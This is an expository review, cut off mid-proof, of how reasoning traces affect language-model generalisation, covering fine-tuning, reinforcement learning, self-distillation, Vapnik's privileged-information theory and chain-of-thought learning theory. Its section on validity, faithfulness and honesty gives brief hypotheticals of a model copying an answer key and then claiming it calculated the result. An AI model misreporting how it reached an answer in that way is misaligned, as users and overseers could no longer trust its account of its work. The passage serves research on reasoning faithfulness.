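# Does supervising reasoning traces change how models generalise, beyond what answers teach?

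## How reasoning steps enter training, and how their effect can be isolated

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model may write "30 cm" at once. Or it may first write that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm and that 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, before giving the answer. The text before the answer is called a reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Researchers first obtained traces by prompting models with requests such as "think step by step", and soon began to train on them too. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) cites STaR, a method from 2022, as an early example. In STaR, a model writes traces and learns from those that end in the right answer.

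Traces are longer and more expensive than answers, so it matters what they add. A model that trains on worked steps and then solves new problems better may do so because of the steps, the answers that came with them, or simply more training. These effects are hard to separate in large models. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, point out that data and model size also affect performance. Developers also combine training methods. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for personal devices, lists imitation of examples, distillation from a teacher and reinforcement learning as stages of one pipeline. We therefore learn little about traces by comparing finished models. Isolating their effect requires experiments that change the trace and keep the rest fixed, and what these can change depends on how the trace enters training.

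### Four routes into training

The most direct route is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further to predict the tokens of example responses. The trace is simply part of the response. If x is the problem and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the trace followed by those of the answer, Shi, Kou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write the loss for one example as

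L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Every token adds one term to the loss, and all terms have equal weight. If a trace has 500 tokens and its answer has 10, the trace accounts for about 98% of the terms. In a set of mathematical problems that Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) built for *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, the answer alone averages 13 tokens and the full trace with its answer averages 4,916, so the trace's share would be above 99%.

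Tokens don't contribute equally to learning, because those the model already predicts well add almost nothing to the loss. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) finds that the main signal comes from a minority of high-loss tokens, most often words that turn the argument in a new direction rather than routine arithmetic. Once a trace has reached "5 + 12 + 13 = 30", the answer is nearly certain, so its ten terms may carry even less than 2% of the signal.

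Shi and colleagues respond with a second stage of training in which only the answer tokens count towards the loss, while the trace remains as context. For one 8-billion-parameter model, this raised a combined score for accuracy and layout from 0.80 to 0.84, though some of the gain may come from the extra training. Using the answer-only loss from the start gave 0.72, and on grade-school problems only 59% of the outputs kept the required layout. Training on the trace tokens evidently taught the model how to lay out a response, though it may have taught other things too.

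Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores instead of examples. The model writes a trace and an answer, and a program checks the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) trained a model called R1-Zero with one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning. The model produced 16 outputs for each question, and each output received an "advantage".

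Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The right ones get an advantage of about +1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Each attempt's advantage applies to its whole output, so training changes the reasoning trace even though the trace itself isn't scored. Everything in a successful attempt becomes more likely, including any false step that didn't spoil the answer.

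In outcome supervision, only the final answer is scored. In the reasoning stage of *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, 83.5% of the prompts ask for an answer that a program compares with a short label, typically 5 tokens long. Yet R1-Zero's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% under this kind of training, so a model can learn to produce long and useful traces without being shown any. In practice, the line between scoring answers and scoring traces is slightly blurred. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for the proportion of the trace in the target language, which scores how the trace is written rather than its reasoning.

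Developers can also score the reasoning steps themselves. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this approach with outcome scoring. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it to chess, because a chess engine can check intermediate claims. The model lists candidate moves and states a win rate for each, such as 87%, before it chooses one. The reward is R = R_form + R_acc + λR_reason, where R_form scores the layout, R_acc scores the chosen move, R_reason is a weighted average of the scores for the individual claims, and λ sets how much R_reason counts.

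After fine-tuning on example traces, an 8-billion-parameter model found the best move 21% of the time. Outcome-only reinforcement learning raised this to 53.4%, and rewarding the reasoning steps as well gave 53.6%. Rewarding the steps therefore made almost no difference to accuracy, but it did affect how often the model chose the move rated highest in its own trace. That share was 96% after fine-tuning, 72% with outcome-only reward, and 98% when the steps were rewarded too.

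Finally, a trace can reach the model indirectly, through a teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, a student model writes an attempt from the problem alone. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, reads the problem, the attempt so far and a worked solution. At each position the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. Zhang and colleagues define the loss as a divergence between the two distributions, averaged over positions. The worked solution is privileged information, which *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines as any signal available in training but not at test time. The student never reads the solution or learns to reproduce it, and the solution affects the student only through the probabilities the teacher assigns along the student's own attempt.

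### What a trace may supply

Suppose that a trace does help. There are at least four things it might be supplying, and they can occur together.

A reasoning trace can give a learner information that rules out wrong rules. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, use the question of which is larger, 8.9 or 8.10. The answer, 8.9, fits the rule "compare the numbers as decimals", but it also fits "choose the number that comes first" and "choose the shorter one". A trace that rewrites 8.9 as 8.90 and compares digit by digit fits only the decimal rule, so a learner who sees it can discard the others after fewer examples.

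Another is extra computation. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so a model that has written "13" can build on it, while a model that answers at once has to compute the whole answer before its first word. The steps could provide this benefit without teaching the model anything. But the evidence that extra computation is enough by itself is weak. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that a model trained on written steps reached 60.2%. The same model given additional internal states but trained only on outcomes did not learn to use them, reaching 33.8%, against 33.0% for training on answers without them.

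A trace may also teach a habit of thought, such as checking a result or abandoning a failing approach, that could carry over to other tasks. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied this in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They fine-tuned a small Llama model on traces showing such habits before training it with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as a Qwen model that already had the habits, and traces with wrong solutions worked as well as traces with right ones. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at its usual score of 30–35%. In this game, then, the habits mattered, but the correctness and length of the traces did not. It is unclear whether the habits would help in other tasks, and the researchers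 worried that habits learned from a single game might generalise badly.

A reasoning trace can also be mostly an imitation target, text whose surface form a model learns to reproduce without otherwise improving. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) deleted 67% of the steps from their training traces. The resulting model used phrases like "wait, but" 45 times as often as before training and wrote nine times as much, but its average score on four mathematics benchmarks was 53.5%, down from 56.7% before training.

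Knowing whether the model writes a trace at test time helps narrow down the explanations for a gain. If explanations appear only in training and the model later answers directly, extra computation cannot account for the gain, and whatever the model learned must be in its parameters. Vladimir Vapnik's theory of privileged information covers this case. If the model must write the trace itself, all four explanations remain possible, and the model must also continue from its own steps, including any errors, after learning from a teacher's. Takanami and Pehlevan analyse a simplified model that trains on a few steps of a numerical procedure and then runs for longer. Depending on the training data, the model may continue correctly, or its small errors may accumulate or even grow exponentially.

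### Valid, faithful and honest

People hope that training on traces will improve answers and also let them trust what a trace says. "Trust" here covers several different properties.

A trace is valid if its steps correctly derive the answer from the problem. A program can check this when the problem is formal enough. Puduppully and colleagues require that each step use only quantities already defined, take the right inputs and do the arithmetic correctly, and that the trace end with the quantity to be found. This check requires only the problem and the text of the trace, with no information about the model.

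A trace is faithful if it reflects what determined the model's answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require that the steps matter to the answer, that the answer depend on them, and that the trace leave out no critical cause. They also list soundness but do not strictly require it, since a model can itself reason badly. Researchers generally test faithfulness by intervening, for instance by altering a step to see whether the answer changes accordingly. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes this causal sense from a weaker one, in which "faithful" means only that the steps agree with the true chain. The weaker sense is close to what this report calls validity.

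Honesty is a property of a model's conduct as a whole. An honest model does not assert what it has reason to think false, and it does not conceal what it did. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the first condition by eliciting a model's beliefs and then checking whether it contradicts them under pressure, so a sincere mistake does not count as a lie.

The triangle problem shows that a trace's validity, its faithfulness and the model's honesty are separate properties. Suppose the prompt contains a stray note, "answer key: 30 cm". If a model takes 30 from the note and then writes out the Pythagorean derivation, its trace is valid but unfaithful. If it also tells the user that it ignored the note, it is dishonest. Another model might ignore the note, take the square root of 169 to be 14, and answer 31. Its trace is invalid but faithful, and the model is honest. A third model might write in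 its trace that it will copy the key and then tell the user that it did the calculation, in which case the trace is faithful but the model is dishonest.

Evidence for one property is therefore weak evidence for the others. The chess result above concerns the accuracy and consistency of the stated win rates, and does not show whether they drove the choice of move.

### Comparisons that isolate the trace

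The obvious comparison is with a model trained on the same problems and answers but no traces. This measures the total effect of adding traces, which is often what a developer wants to know. It does not show which of the four contributions is responsible, because removing the traces also removes most of the training tokens and, usually, the writing of steps at test time. The comparison can also mislead when the starting model already writes traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) studies how fine-tuning on bare answers can make such a model stop writing them. When that happens, answer-only training looks bad partly because the model has lost a behaviour it started with. The training data can easily differ in other ways too. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two variants from the same base model and data mix, one with traces and one without, but the data for the variant with traces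 also excludes every conversation that lacks one.

A less drastic version keeps the trace in the context but excludes its tokens from the loss. In *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation* (2026), models trained this way answered better than models trained on both the trace and the answer. Both groups could already reason in writing before this training, so the result is about the value of imitating more traces and doesn't show whether having traces at all is useful.

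Varying the trace while keeping the answer fixed better isolates the effect of the steps' content. Zhang and colleagues use six versions of each problem with the same answer, ranging from the answer alone, to a brief gist, to the full trace. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, kept only the beginning and end of each trace. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on these shortened traces averaged 75.2% on three benchmarks, against 73.5% with full traces. Such comparisons can show that models learn more from one kind of trace than another, but traces that differ in content usually differ in length too. A capable model may also fill gaps in a trace from what it already knows, so the result may not hold for a model trained from scratch.

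Damaged traces test whether the meaning matters. Experimenters can scramble the steps, corrupt their contents, or swap in traces from unrelated problems. Li and colleagues trained a model on 4,618 traces in several states of damage and averaged its accuracy over the same four benchmarks:

| Training traces | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (the model before training) | 56.7 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
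| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |

When a gain survives the damage, as it mostly does with 70% of the digits replaced, the damaged feature was not necessary for it. A lost gain is harder to interpret, because damaged traces can do harm of their own. The model trained with all digits replaced did far worse than the untrained model, presumably because it had learned to write nonsense and then had to base its answer on it. The gap between intact and damaged traces may therefore overstate what the intact ones contribute, so it helps to compare both with an answer-only model.

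When only the teacher is given the solution, the natural control is the same teacher without it. Any further gain with the solution is what the solution adds to distillation. Zhang and colleagues note that if the teacher and student were otherwise identical, removing the solution would make their distributions identical too, leaving the student with nothing to learn at first. In their main set-up, the two still differ because the teacher scores in a mode meant for extended reasoning while the student answers directly. Zhang and colleagues also test a teacher given the answer to a different problem, which separates the effect of the hint's content from the effect of having a hint at all.

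If the true solution adds nothing in such a test, it may contain nothing useful, or the teacher may have failed to use it. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) therefore tests the teacher directly. It gives the teacher the problem alone, a shuffled reference or the true solution, then checks whether the teacher can solve problems that the base model fails, fix a solution that a student began incorrectly, and locate the error.

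## Learning with a teacher who explains: Vapnik's theory of privileged information

Well before anyone trained language models on reasoning traces, learning theorists asked what a machine could gain from explanations available only during training. Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed a framework in *A new learning paradigm* (2009), and Vapnik and Izmailov developed it further in *Learning Using Privileged Information* (2015). They start from the common belief that human students need far fewer examples than machines do, and suggest that this is because students have a teacher who explains.

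In ordinary supervised learning, each training example is a pair (x, y), where x describes a case and y is its label. Vapnik's framework uses triples (x, x\*, y), in which a teacher adds the privileged information x\*. The goal is still to learn a rule f(x) that makes as few errors as possible on new cases, where only x is available.

Suppose x is the image of a biopsy and y records whether the tissue is cancerous. A pathologist's report on the image can serve as x\*. During an operation there is no time to wait for a report, so the final rule must work from pixels alone. Privileged information may also come from the future. To predict a patient's condition three weeks after surgery, one can train on past patients' records of complications in the first two weeks. Gavrilov's slides *SVM+* (2012) describe a stranger case from the 2009 work. The task was to tell handwritten fives from eights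 in 10-by-10-pixel images, and x\* was a "poetic" description of each digit, which the experimenters coded as 21 features such as stability and aggressiveness.

### Slow and fast learning

How much x\* can help depends on how quickly a machine learns without it. Learning theory measures the flexibility of a set of rules by its VC dimension h, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight-line rules on nine features have h = 10. If n is the number of training examples, and we drop constants and logarithms, the excess error (the gap between the learned rule and the best rule in the set) is at most about

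- h/n if some rule in the set fits all the training examples, and
- √(h/n) if none does.

With h = 10 and a target excess error of 0.01, the fast rate requires 10/n = 0.01, so n = 1,000. The slow rate requires √(10/n) = 0.01, so n = 100,000.

The gap arises because bad rules are harder to reject when no rule is perfect. If a perfect rule exists, the learner can discard any other rule after a single mistake, and a rule that errs 1% of the time has only about a 1% chance of getting through 460 examples without one. When even the best rule errs on a quarter of cases, one mistake is only weak evidence against a rule. The learner has to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 26%, and with 1,875 examples, chance typically shifts an observed rate by about one percentage point.

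### SVM+ and the hard examples

Vapnik's idea was that a teacher could move the learner from the slow rate to the fast one by indicating which examples are hard. He worked it out for the support vector machine (SVM), a method that separates two classes, labelled +1 and −1, with as wide a margin as possible. An SVM gives each example the score w·x + b and looks for the weights w and the constant b that minimise

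½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

Each slack variable ξᵢ measures how far an example falls short of the required margin of 1. A positive example with a score of 0.3 is on the right side of the boundary but too close to it, so its slack is 0.7. If the score is −0.4, the rule gets the example wrong and the slack is 1.4. The setting C determines how heavily slack counts against a rule.

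With N features, the SVM must estimate N weights if the classes separate cleanly. Otherwise it must also estimate n slacks, one for each training example, so it has more unknowns than examples. Vapnik and Izmailov guess that this is why learning slows down. To support the guess, they imagine an oracle that supplies the slacks of the best possible rule. An example with a known slack of 1.4 then needs to score only −0.4 or more. The learner no longer has to decide which errors to accept, and Vapnik and Izmailov state a bound under which the excess error falls as h/n. In the example above, the learner would need 99,000 fewer training cases with the oracle.

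No real teacher knows the slacks. SVM+ therefore estimates them from the privileged information, replacing each ξᵢ with a correcting function w\*·xᵢ\* + b\*. It minimises

½(‖w‖² + γ‖w\*‖²) + C Σᵢ (w\*·xᵢ\* + b\*),

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w\*·xᵢ\* + b\*), with no correction below zero. If pathologists write "abnormal cells of unclear origin" mostly about images that pixel rules get wrong, the method can learn to allow such images a large slack. For 1,000 biopsies whose reports are coded as 20 features, it estimates 21 numbers in place of 1,000 separate slacks. After training, the correcting function has no further use, and the rule w·x + b works from the image alone.

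SVM+ has a weaker guarantee than the oracle. Its bound has a term of order (h + h\*)/n, where h\* is the VC dimension of the correcting functions, but it also depends on how quickly the method finds a good correcting function. In standard situations this happens at the slow rate √(h\*/n). With h\* = 1, a target of 0.01 would then take about 10,000 examples, a tenth as many as without the teacher, because the correcting functions are simple and not because the rate is faster. To do better, the teacher must choose a language that makes hard cases especially easy to recognise. Vapnik and Izmailov only guess that a good teacher can do this.

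### Similarity control, knowledge transfer and distillation

Vapnik and Izmailov call the mechanism in SVM+ similarity control. An ordinary SVM weights each training example using the similarities between the inputs, K(xᵢ, xⱼ). SVM+ also uses the similarities between the teacher's comments, K\*(xᵢ\*, xⱼ\*). Two images may have similar pixels but different comments, and this changes the weights they receive. Gavrilov notes that SVM+ can also disregard the comments, because it becomes an ordinary SVM as γ shrinks to zero. SVM+ has four settings to tune, whereas an ordinary SVM has two.

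Their other mechanism, knowledge transfer, tries to carry over what the teacher's language expresses. It first learns a rule that predicts y from x\*. A simple rule may be enough for reports, because they use a specialised vocabulary, while rules on pixels have to be flexible. The method then breaks the rule into a few components, such as the important features of the report, and learns to estimate each one from x. Finally, it builds a classifier on these estimates. They hope that several small estimation problems are easier to solve than one large one.

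Vapnik and Izmailov tested this by training classifiers to spot targets in aerial video. A wide-view, low-resolution camera supplied 15 ordinary features, and a narrow-view, high-resolution camera supplied 116 privileged ones. They trained on sets of 64 to 192 images and averaged the results over 50 random draws. With 192 images, transfer closed almost 70% of the gap between a classifier using only the ordinary features and one using the privileged features. The classifier with transferred knowledge still made twice as many errors as the one using the privileged features. The benefit of transfer grew with the number of examples, but the experiment used too few to show what happens when data are plentiful.

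*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) connected this work to distillation, in which a small model learns to match a large one's predictions. The paper's method, generalised distillation, has three steps.

1. Train a teacher to predict y from x\*.
2. Turn the teacher's outputs into soft labels sᵢ, which are probabilities such as "73% cancer, 27% healthy". A temperature T controls how even they are: scores of 2 and 0 give 88% and 12% at T = 1, and 73% and 27% at T = 2.
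3. Train a student on x to minimise (1 − λ) × (loss against yᵢ) + λ × (loss against sᵢ), where λ sets how much the student imitates the teacher.

If x\* is the same as x and the teacher is the more flexible model, this is ordinary distillation. If x\* is privileged and the teacher is the simpler model, it is Vapnik's setting.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain why this should work by assuming certain learning rates. The student learns at the slow rate 1/√n on its own, while the teacher, which has a better description of the data, learns at 1/n. The student learns from the teacher at 1/n^α, with α between ½ and 1. Learning through the teacher helps if the teacher's set of rules is small and contains a good approximation to the truth, and if α is above ½. They believe, plausibly but without proof, that α is usually above ½ because a soft label carries more information than a plain one.

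Wang (2019), in *Everything old is new again*, proved a speed-up in a narrower case. The proof assumes that the predictors are linear, the loss is smooth and convex, and the best student's predictions are close to the teacher's, so the student only has to search near the teacher. For ordinary distillation with a target excess error of 10⁻⁶, the best student's loss then has to be around 10⁻³ to get the fast rate, instead of around 10⁻⁶. With privileged information, Wang must also assume that a good predictor on x\* can be converted into a good predictor on x, which is most of what we would like to find out.

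### Conditions for a guarantee

The most explicit answer to the question of what makes a good teacher dates from 2010. Pechyony and Vapnik, in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, studied a general version of SVM+ called privileged empirical risk minimisation. It chooses a decision rule h(x) and a correcting function φ(x\*) together. It tries to make the loss of φ small, and penalises h wherever its loss exceeds that of φ. Their theorem promises that the error of h approaches that of the best rule at a rate of about 1/n, provided that

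- some correcting function has a decision rule that does at least as well as it on every possible example;
- some such correcting function has exactly the same loss as the best decision rule on every possible example;
- any pair (h, φ) in which φ looks better than that function, but h fails to keep up with it, fails by at least some fixed amount on average; and
- the penalty is heavy enough and n exceeds a threshold that depends on the flexibility of both sets of functions.

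The hardest condition to meet is that the teacher's language must mark exactly the cases that the best rule on x gets wrong, and by the right amount. Otherwise, the bound still tightens at the rate 1/n, but towards an error that may be higher than the best rule's.

Pechyony and Vapnik also constructed a problem with four possible inputs in which the teacher provably helps. The best rule errs with probability ¼ − 2ε, and a very different rule errs with probability ¼ + ε. If ε = 0.001, these rates are 24.8% and 25.1%, and an ordinary learner needs many examples to tell the rules apart. The teacher describes the inputs so that no correcting function resembles the bad rule. Every correcting function that the bad rule can match has an error of at least ½, so the learner soon rejects the bad rule. The ordinary learner stays at the slow rate until it has seen about 55,000 examples, while the one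 with a teacher learns at the fast rate. The example shows that such teachers can exist, although this one had to know in advance which wrong rule would mislead the student.

Sharoni and Sabato (2023), in *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM*, found an error in the theory. Pechyony and Vapnik had claimed that the combined problem has VC dimension d + d\*, where d is the VC dimension of the decision rules and d\* is that of the correcting functions. Sharoni and Sabato built a counterexample in which d\* = d but the combined dimension is 3d, not 2d. They proved a corrected upper bound of about 13.8(d + d\* + 1). This bound still grows in proportion to d + d\*, so the correction affects the constants more than the rate.

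Sharoni and Sabato's other result, which matters more for the theory's promise, is for a version with yes-or-no losses, in which the correcting function marks training examples to ignore. Ignored examples still count as errors in the bound, so privileged information can improve the guarantee only by speeding up convergence. They compared the best available guarantees with and without privileged information, and found that the guarantee with it can be better only if d\* is at most about 2.25d. Rules on high-resolution images will often be too flexible to meet this limit, even though such images would be a natural choice of x\* for a classifier that must work from low-resolution ones.

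This is a limit on worst-case guarantees, so a particular learner may still gain. Practical methods minimise a smooth substitute for the number of errors, and Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information identifying outliers might bring this substitute closer to the real target.

### Whether the gains come from the privileged information

Many experiments have reported gains from privileged information. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2024), Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues reran several of these experiments to find out where the gains came from.

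One was a synthetic test from Lopez-Paz and colleagues with 50 input features. The privileged information was each example's exact position relative to the true boundary, before noise affected the label. With 200 training examples, the student reached 95% accuracy, against 87% for a model without a teacher. Provodin and colleagues gave the unaided model more data, and its accuracy rose to 92% with 500 examples, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000, which erased the student's advantage. They count this against the method, since real teachers rarely have such perfect information. But the theory also predicts this result, because privileged information is supposed to reduce the number of examples needed, and here a student with 200 examples matched an unaided model with about 2,000. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had already written that a teacher helps most when data are scarce.

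Other results are harder to defend. In a test on handwritten digits, the teacher learned from images of 28 by 28 pixels and the student from images of 7 by 7. The original experiment stopped after 50 passes through the data, when the student was ahead of a model trained without a teacher. When Provodin and colleagues continued the training, the lead disappeared. The method had not saved computation either, because the teacher also needed 50 passes.

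They also examined TRAM, which trains a network with two output branches that share internal features. One branch receives the privileged information during training, and the other learns to work without it. TRAM's developers had reported that it could explain away random labels. Provodin and colleagues replaced the privileged information with zeros and got the same performance. TRAM's early advantage over an ordinary network therefore came from its architecture, and the ordinary network caught up with enough training. A researcher who compared TRAM only with an ordinary network would have attributed the gain to the privileged information.

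Finally, they tried both methods on four real datasets. The first two rows below show a ranking score, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the other two show accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | No privileged information | Generalised distillation | TRAM | Teacher that keeps the privileged information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat buyers | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
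| Hazardous asteroids | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoking and drinking | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The last column shows that the extra features were informative, but neither method transferred any of that benefit to a model that had to work without them.

This is a serious problem for the methods, but I don't think it refutes Vapnik's idea. The datasets are fairly large, with up to about 900,000 records, so a teacher had little shortage of examples to make up for. The privileged features were also ordinary columns of data, such as clicks, age and income, rather than explanations. Provodin and colleagues accept that their findings do not rule out knowledge transfer. But the findings do show that a useful x\* and a better student are not enough to establish it, because the student may have improved for another reason.

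Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, try to measure the value of x\* before anyone chooses a method. They separate its potential, meaning how much a model would gain if it could always see x\*, from its realisation, meaning how much of that gain survives when x\* is gone. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the average error of a whole distribution over rules, and charges for moving away from a prior distribution fixed in advance. The central quantity is

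Z = the average of e^(−λr) over the prior,

where r is a rule's training error and λ sets how strongly errors count. Z is large when many of the rules in the prior fit the data. The measure of potential is log Z\* − log Z, where Z\* is the same average for rules that can see x\*. Suppose the prior contains two equally likely rules with errors of 0.2 and 0.4, that seeing x\* lowers the first error to 0.1, and that λ = 10. Then Z is about 0.077, Z\* is about 0.193, and the measure is about 0.92. A positive value means that the model with x\* has the tighter upper bound on its error.

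In one test, Bokov and colleagues estimated a mixture of two overlapping clusters from only eight points, with each point's cluster as the privileged information. Across different amounts of overlap, the measure correlated strongly with the gain on test data (r = 0.911). In another test, they trained a classifier to learn a circular boundary from 50 points. Labels near the boundary were unreliable, and x\* was a noisy indication of how close each point lay to it. As they made x\* noisier, the measure and the gain in accuracy shrank towards zero together.

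These results are encouraging for small problems, but the bounds do not strictly apply, because they require a loss with an upper limit and both tests used a loss without one. In the cluster test, the measure also cannot be positive, since a point together with its label is never more probable than the point alone, so only the measure's size was informative.

The treatment of realisation has a deeper problem. Bokov and colleagues give a condition under which the model that has lost x\* would have a tighter bound than one that never had it, but this condition can never hold. By their own lemma, the model that never had x\* has the tightest bound of any distribution over ordinary rules with that prior, and the model that has lost x\* is one of those distributions. The model that has lost x\* may well make fewer errors in practice, but comparing the bounds cannot show it.

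### Reasoning traces as privileged information

A worked solution fits the triple format, with the problem as x, the trace as x\* and the answer as y. Everything in a valid trace follows from the problem, so the learner lacks the ability to work it out rather than the information needed to do so. *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (2026) calls such cases model-limited, and calls cases where the context does not contain the information data-limited. In both, its analysis assumes that the model cannot recover the privileged information from the context alone, so a trace the model could have written unaided does not meet the assumption.

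Traces meet the requirement for a simple rule in the teacher's language, but that rule can be too simple to help the student. Anyone who reads "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" can give the perimeter without knowing any geometry. A teacher in generalised distillation could learn to copy the last number, and its soft labels would then be the same as the ordinary labels. To be useful, the transfer would have to carry intermediate results such as the 13, as the components do in Vapnik and Izmailov's knowledge transfer.

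The mechanism of SVM+ fits less well. SVM+ speeds up learning by making allowances for examples that the best rule gets wrong, and a set of mathematical problems with checked answers should contain few of those. If one of the candidate rules gets every answer right, the fast rate applies without a teacher. A trace would have to help in another way, for instance by ruling out wrong rules that happen to give right answers, which is the subject of the theory of chain-of-thought information. The bounds are also not very informative for models of this size. If h were a billion, even the fast rate would require a hundred billion examples to reach an excess error of 0.01.

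Common training practice breaks two further assumptions. In supervised fine-tuning on traces, the model has to write the trace itself at test time, so the trace is a target and not privileged information. Lopez-Paz and colleagues considered a similar approach, predicting x\* from x and then using the prediction, but rejected it as cumbersome because writing a pathologist's report is probably harder than classifying the image. Language models that reason before answering do much the same thing, and Vapnik's framework doesn't explain when it should work.

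Bokov and colleagues state the other assumption, that x\* does not depend on the learner. A textbook solution meets this assumption, but the traces that STaR selects from a model's own attempts do not. The teacher's probabilities in on-policy self-distillation also violate it, because they depend on the student's attempt.

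## When steps tell the learner more than answers do: the theory of chain-of-thought information

In 2025, Altabaa and colleagues built a theory of how traces can speed up learning by exposing wrong rules that often give right answers. It measures the value of a trace by how many answer-only examples one example with a trace can replace.

In this theory, a rule h takes a problem x and returns an answer and a trace. The learner has a set H of candidate rules, one of which, h₀, produced the training data. Each training example contains a problem and h₀'s answer and trace for it, but the learner is tested only on its answers.

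### Two kinds of error

A rule can be wrong in two senses.

- Its end-to-end risk is the probability, over random problems, that its answer differs from h₀'s.
- Its chain-of-thought risk is the probability that its answer or its trace differs from h₀'s.

End-to-end risk and chain-of-thought risk can differ widely. Suppose h₀ finds the perimeter of a right triangle by first writing down the third side, while a second rule first writes down the square of the third side. If both always reach the same perimeter, the second rule has an end-to-end risk of 0 and a chain-of-thought risk of 1.

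Training on traces reduces the chain-of-thought risk, but the test measures the end-to-end risk. Standard learning theory assumes that training and testing measure the same error, so its formulas for how many examples are needed do not carry over directly. A wrong answer counts towards both risks, so the end-to-end risk cannot exceed the chain-of-thought risk. The difficulty is working out how low the chain-of-thought risk must be for the answers to be good enough.

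Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, avoided this difficulty. To guarantee that at most a fraction ε of answers are wrong, they guaranteed that at most a fraction ε of whole traces are wrong. Their rules resemble language models: one function f reads the text so far and produces the next token, and after T applications the last token is the answer. If d is the VC dimension of the set of candidate functions, the number of examples needed, without constants and minor terms, is about

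- dT/ε with answers alone, and
- d log T/ε with traces.

Traces help here because each contains T solved examples of the next-token task, all for the same f. An answer shows only the result of applying f T times. For T = 1,000, log T is about 7. Joshi and colleagues also constructed a case in which the number of answers needed to learn from answers alone grows at least linearly with T. With d = 10 and T = 1,000, for any learner that sees fewer than 5,000 answers, there is a target rule that gives it at least an 80% chance of being wrong on at least a quarter of problems.

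Later work improved these results. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) showed that with traces, the number of examples needed does not have to grow with T. With answers alone, it can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear, so trace length alone does not determine how much traces reduce the number of examples needed. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Li, 2026) proved that learning to reproduce whole traces takes no more examples, in the worst case, than learning to predict one token, but Li's method is too slow to run in practice. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) matched Li's rate for two-symbol alphabets with a simple algorithm that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and takes a majority vote on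 each token.

These results all bound the chain-of-thought risk, and such bounds can miss part of the benefit of traces. When H contains a finite number of rules, |H|, Joshi and colleagues' bound is about ln|H|/ε with or without traces, so on that analysis traces would add nothing.

### Measuring what a trace adds

Altabaa and colleagues start by asking how easily a learner could tell a rule h from the true rule. They define the chain-of-thought information between the two as

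I(h₀, h) = −ln P(h gives the same answer and the same trace as h₀).

The information is 0 if the two rules agree on every problem, 0.69 if they agree on half, and infinite if they never agree. For a target error ε, they then define

I(ε) = the smallest I(h₀, h) among rules whose end-to-end risk exceeds ε.

This minimum includes only rules with too many wrong answers. It excludes the triangle rule that begins with a square, because that rule's answers are right. The definition takes the smallest value because the learner has to reject even the bad rule that looks most like h₀.

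The main result replaces ε with I(ε), so the number of examples needed falls from about d/ε to about d/I(ε), where d measures the size of the set of rules. The d/ε rate is already the fast rate from Vapnik's theory. I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so the guarantee cannot get worse as long as some rule in H fits both the answers and the traces. One worked example replaces roughly I(ε)/ε answer-only examples.

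The proof for finite H takes four steps. The learner may choose any rule that matches every answer and trace in the training data.

1. Take a bad rule, meaning one whose end-to-end risk exceeds ε. By definition, it matches h₀ on a random problem with probability at most e^(−I(ε)).
2. The probability that it matches on all m independent training examples is therefore at most e^(−m·I(ε)).
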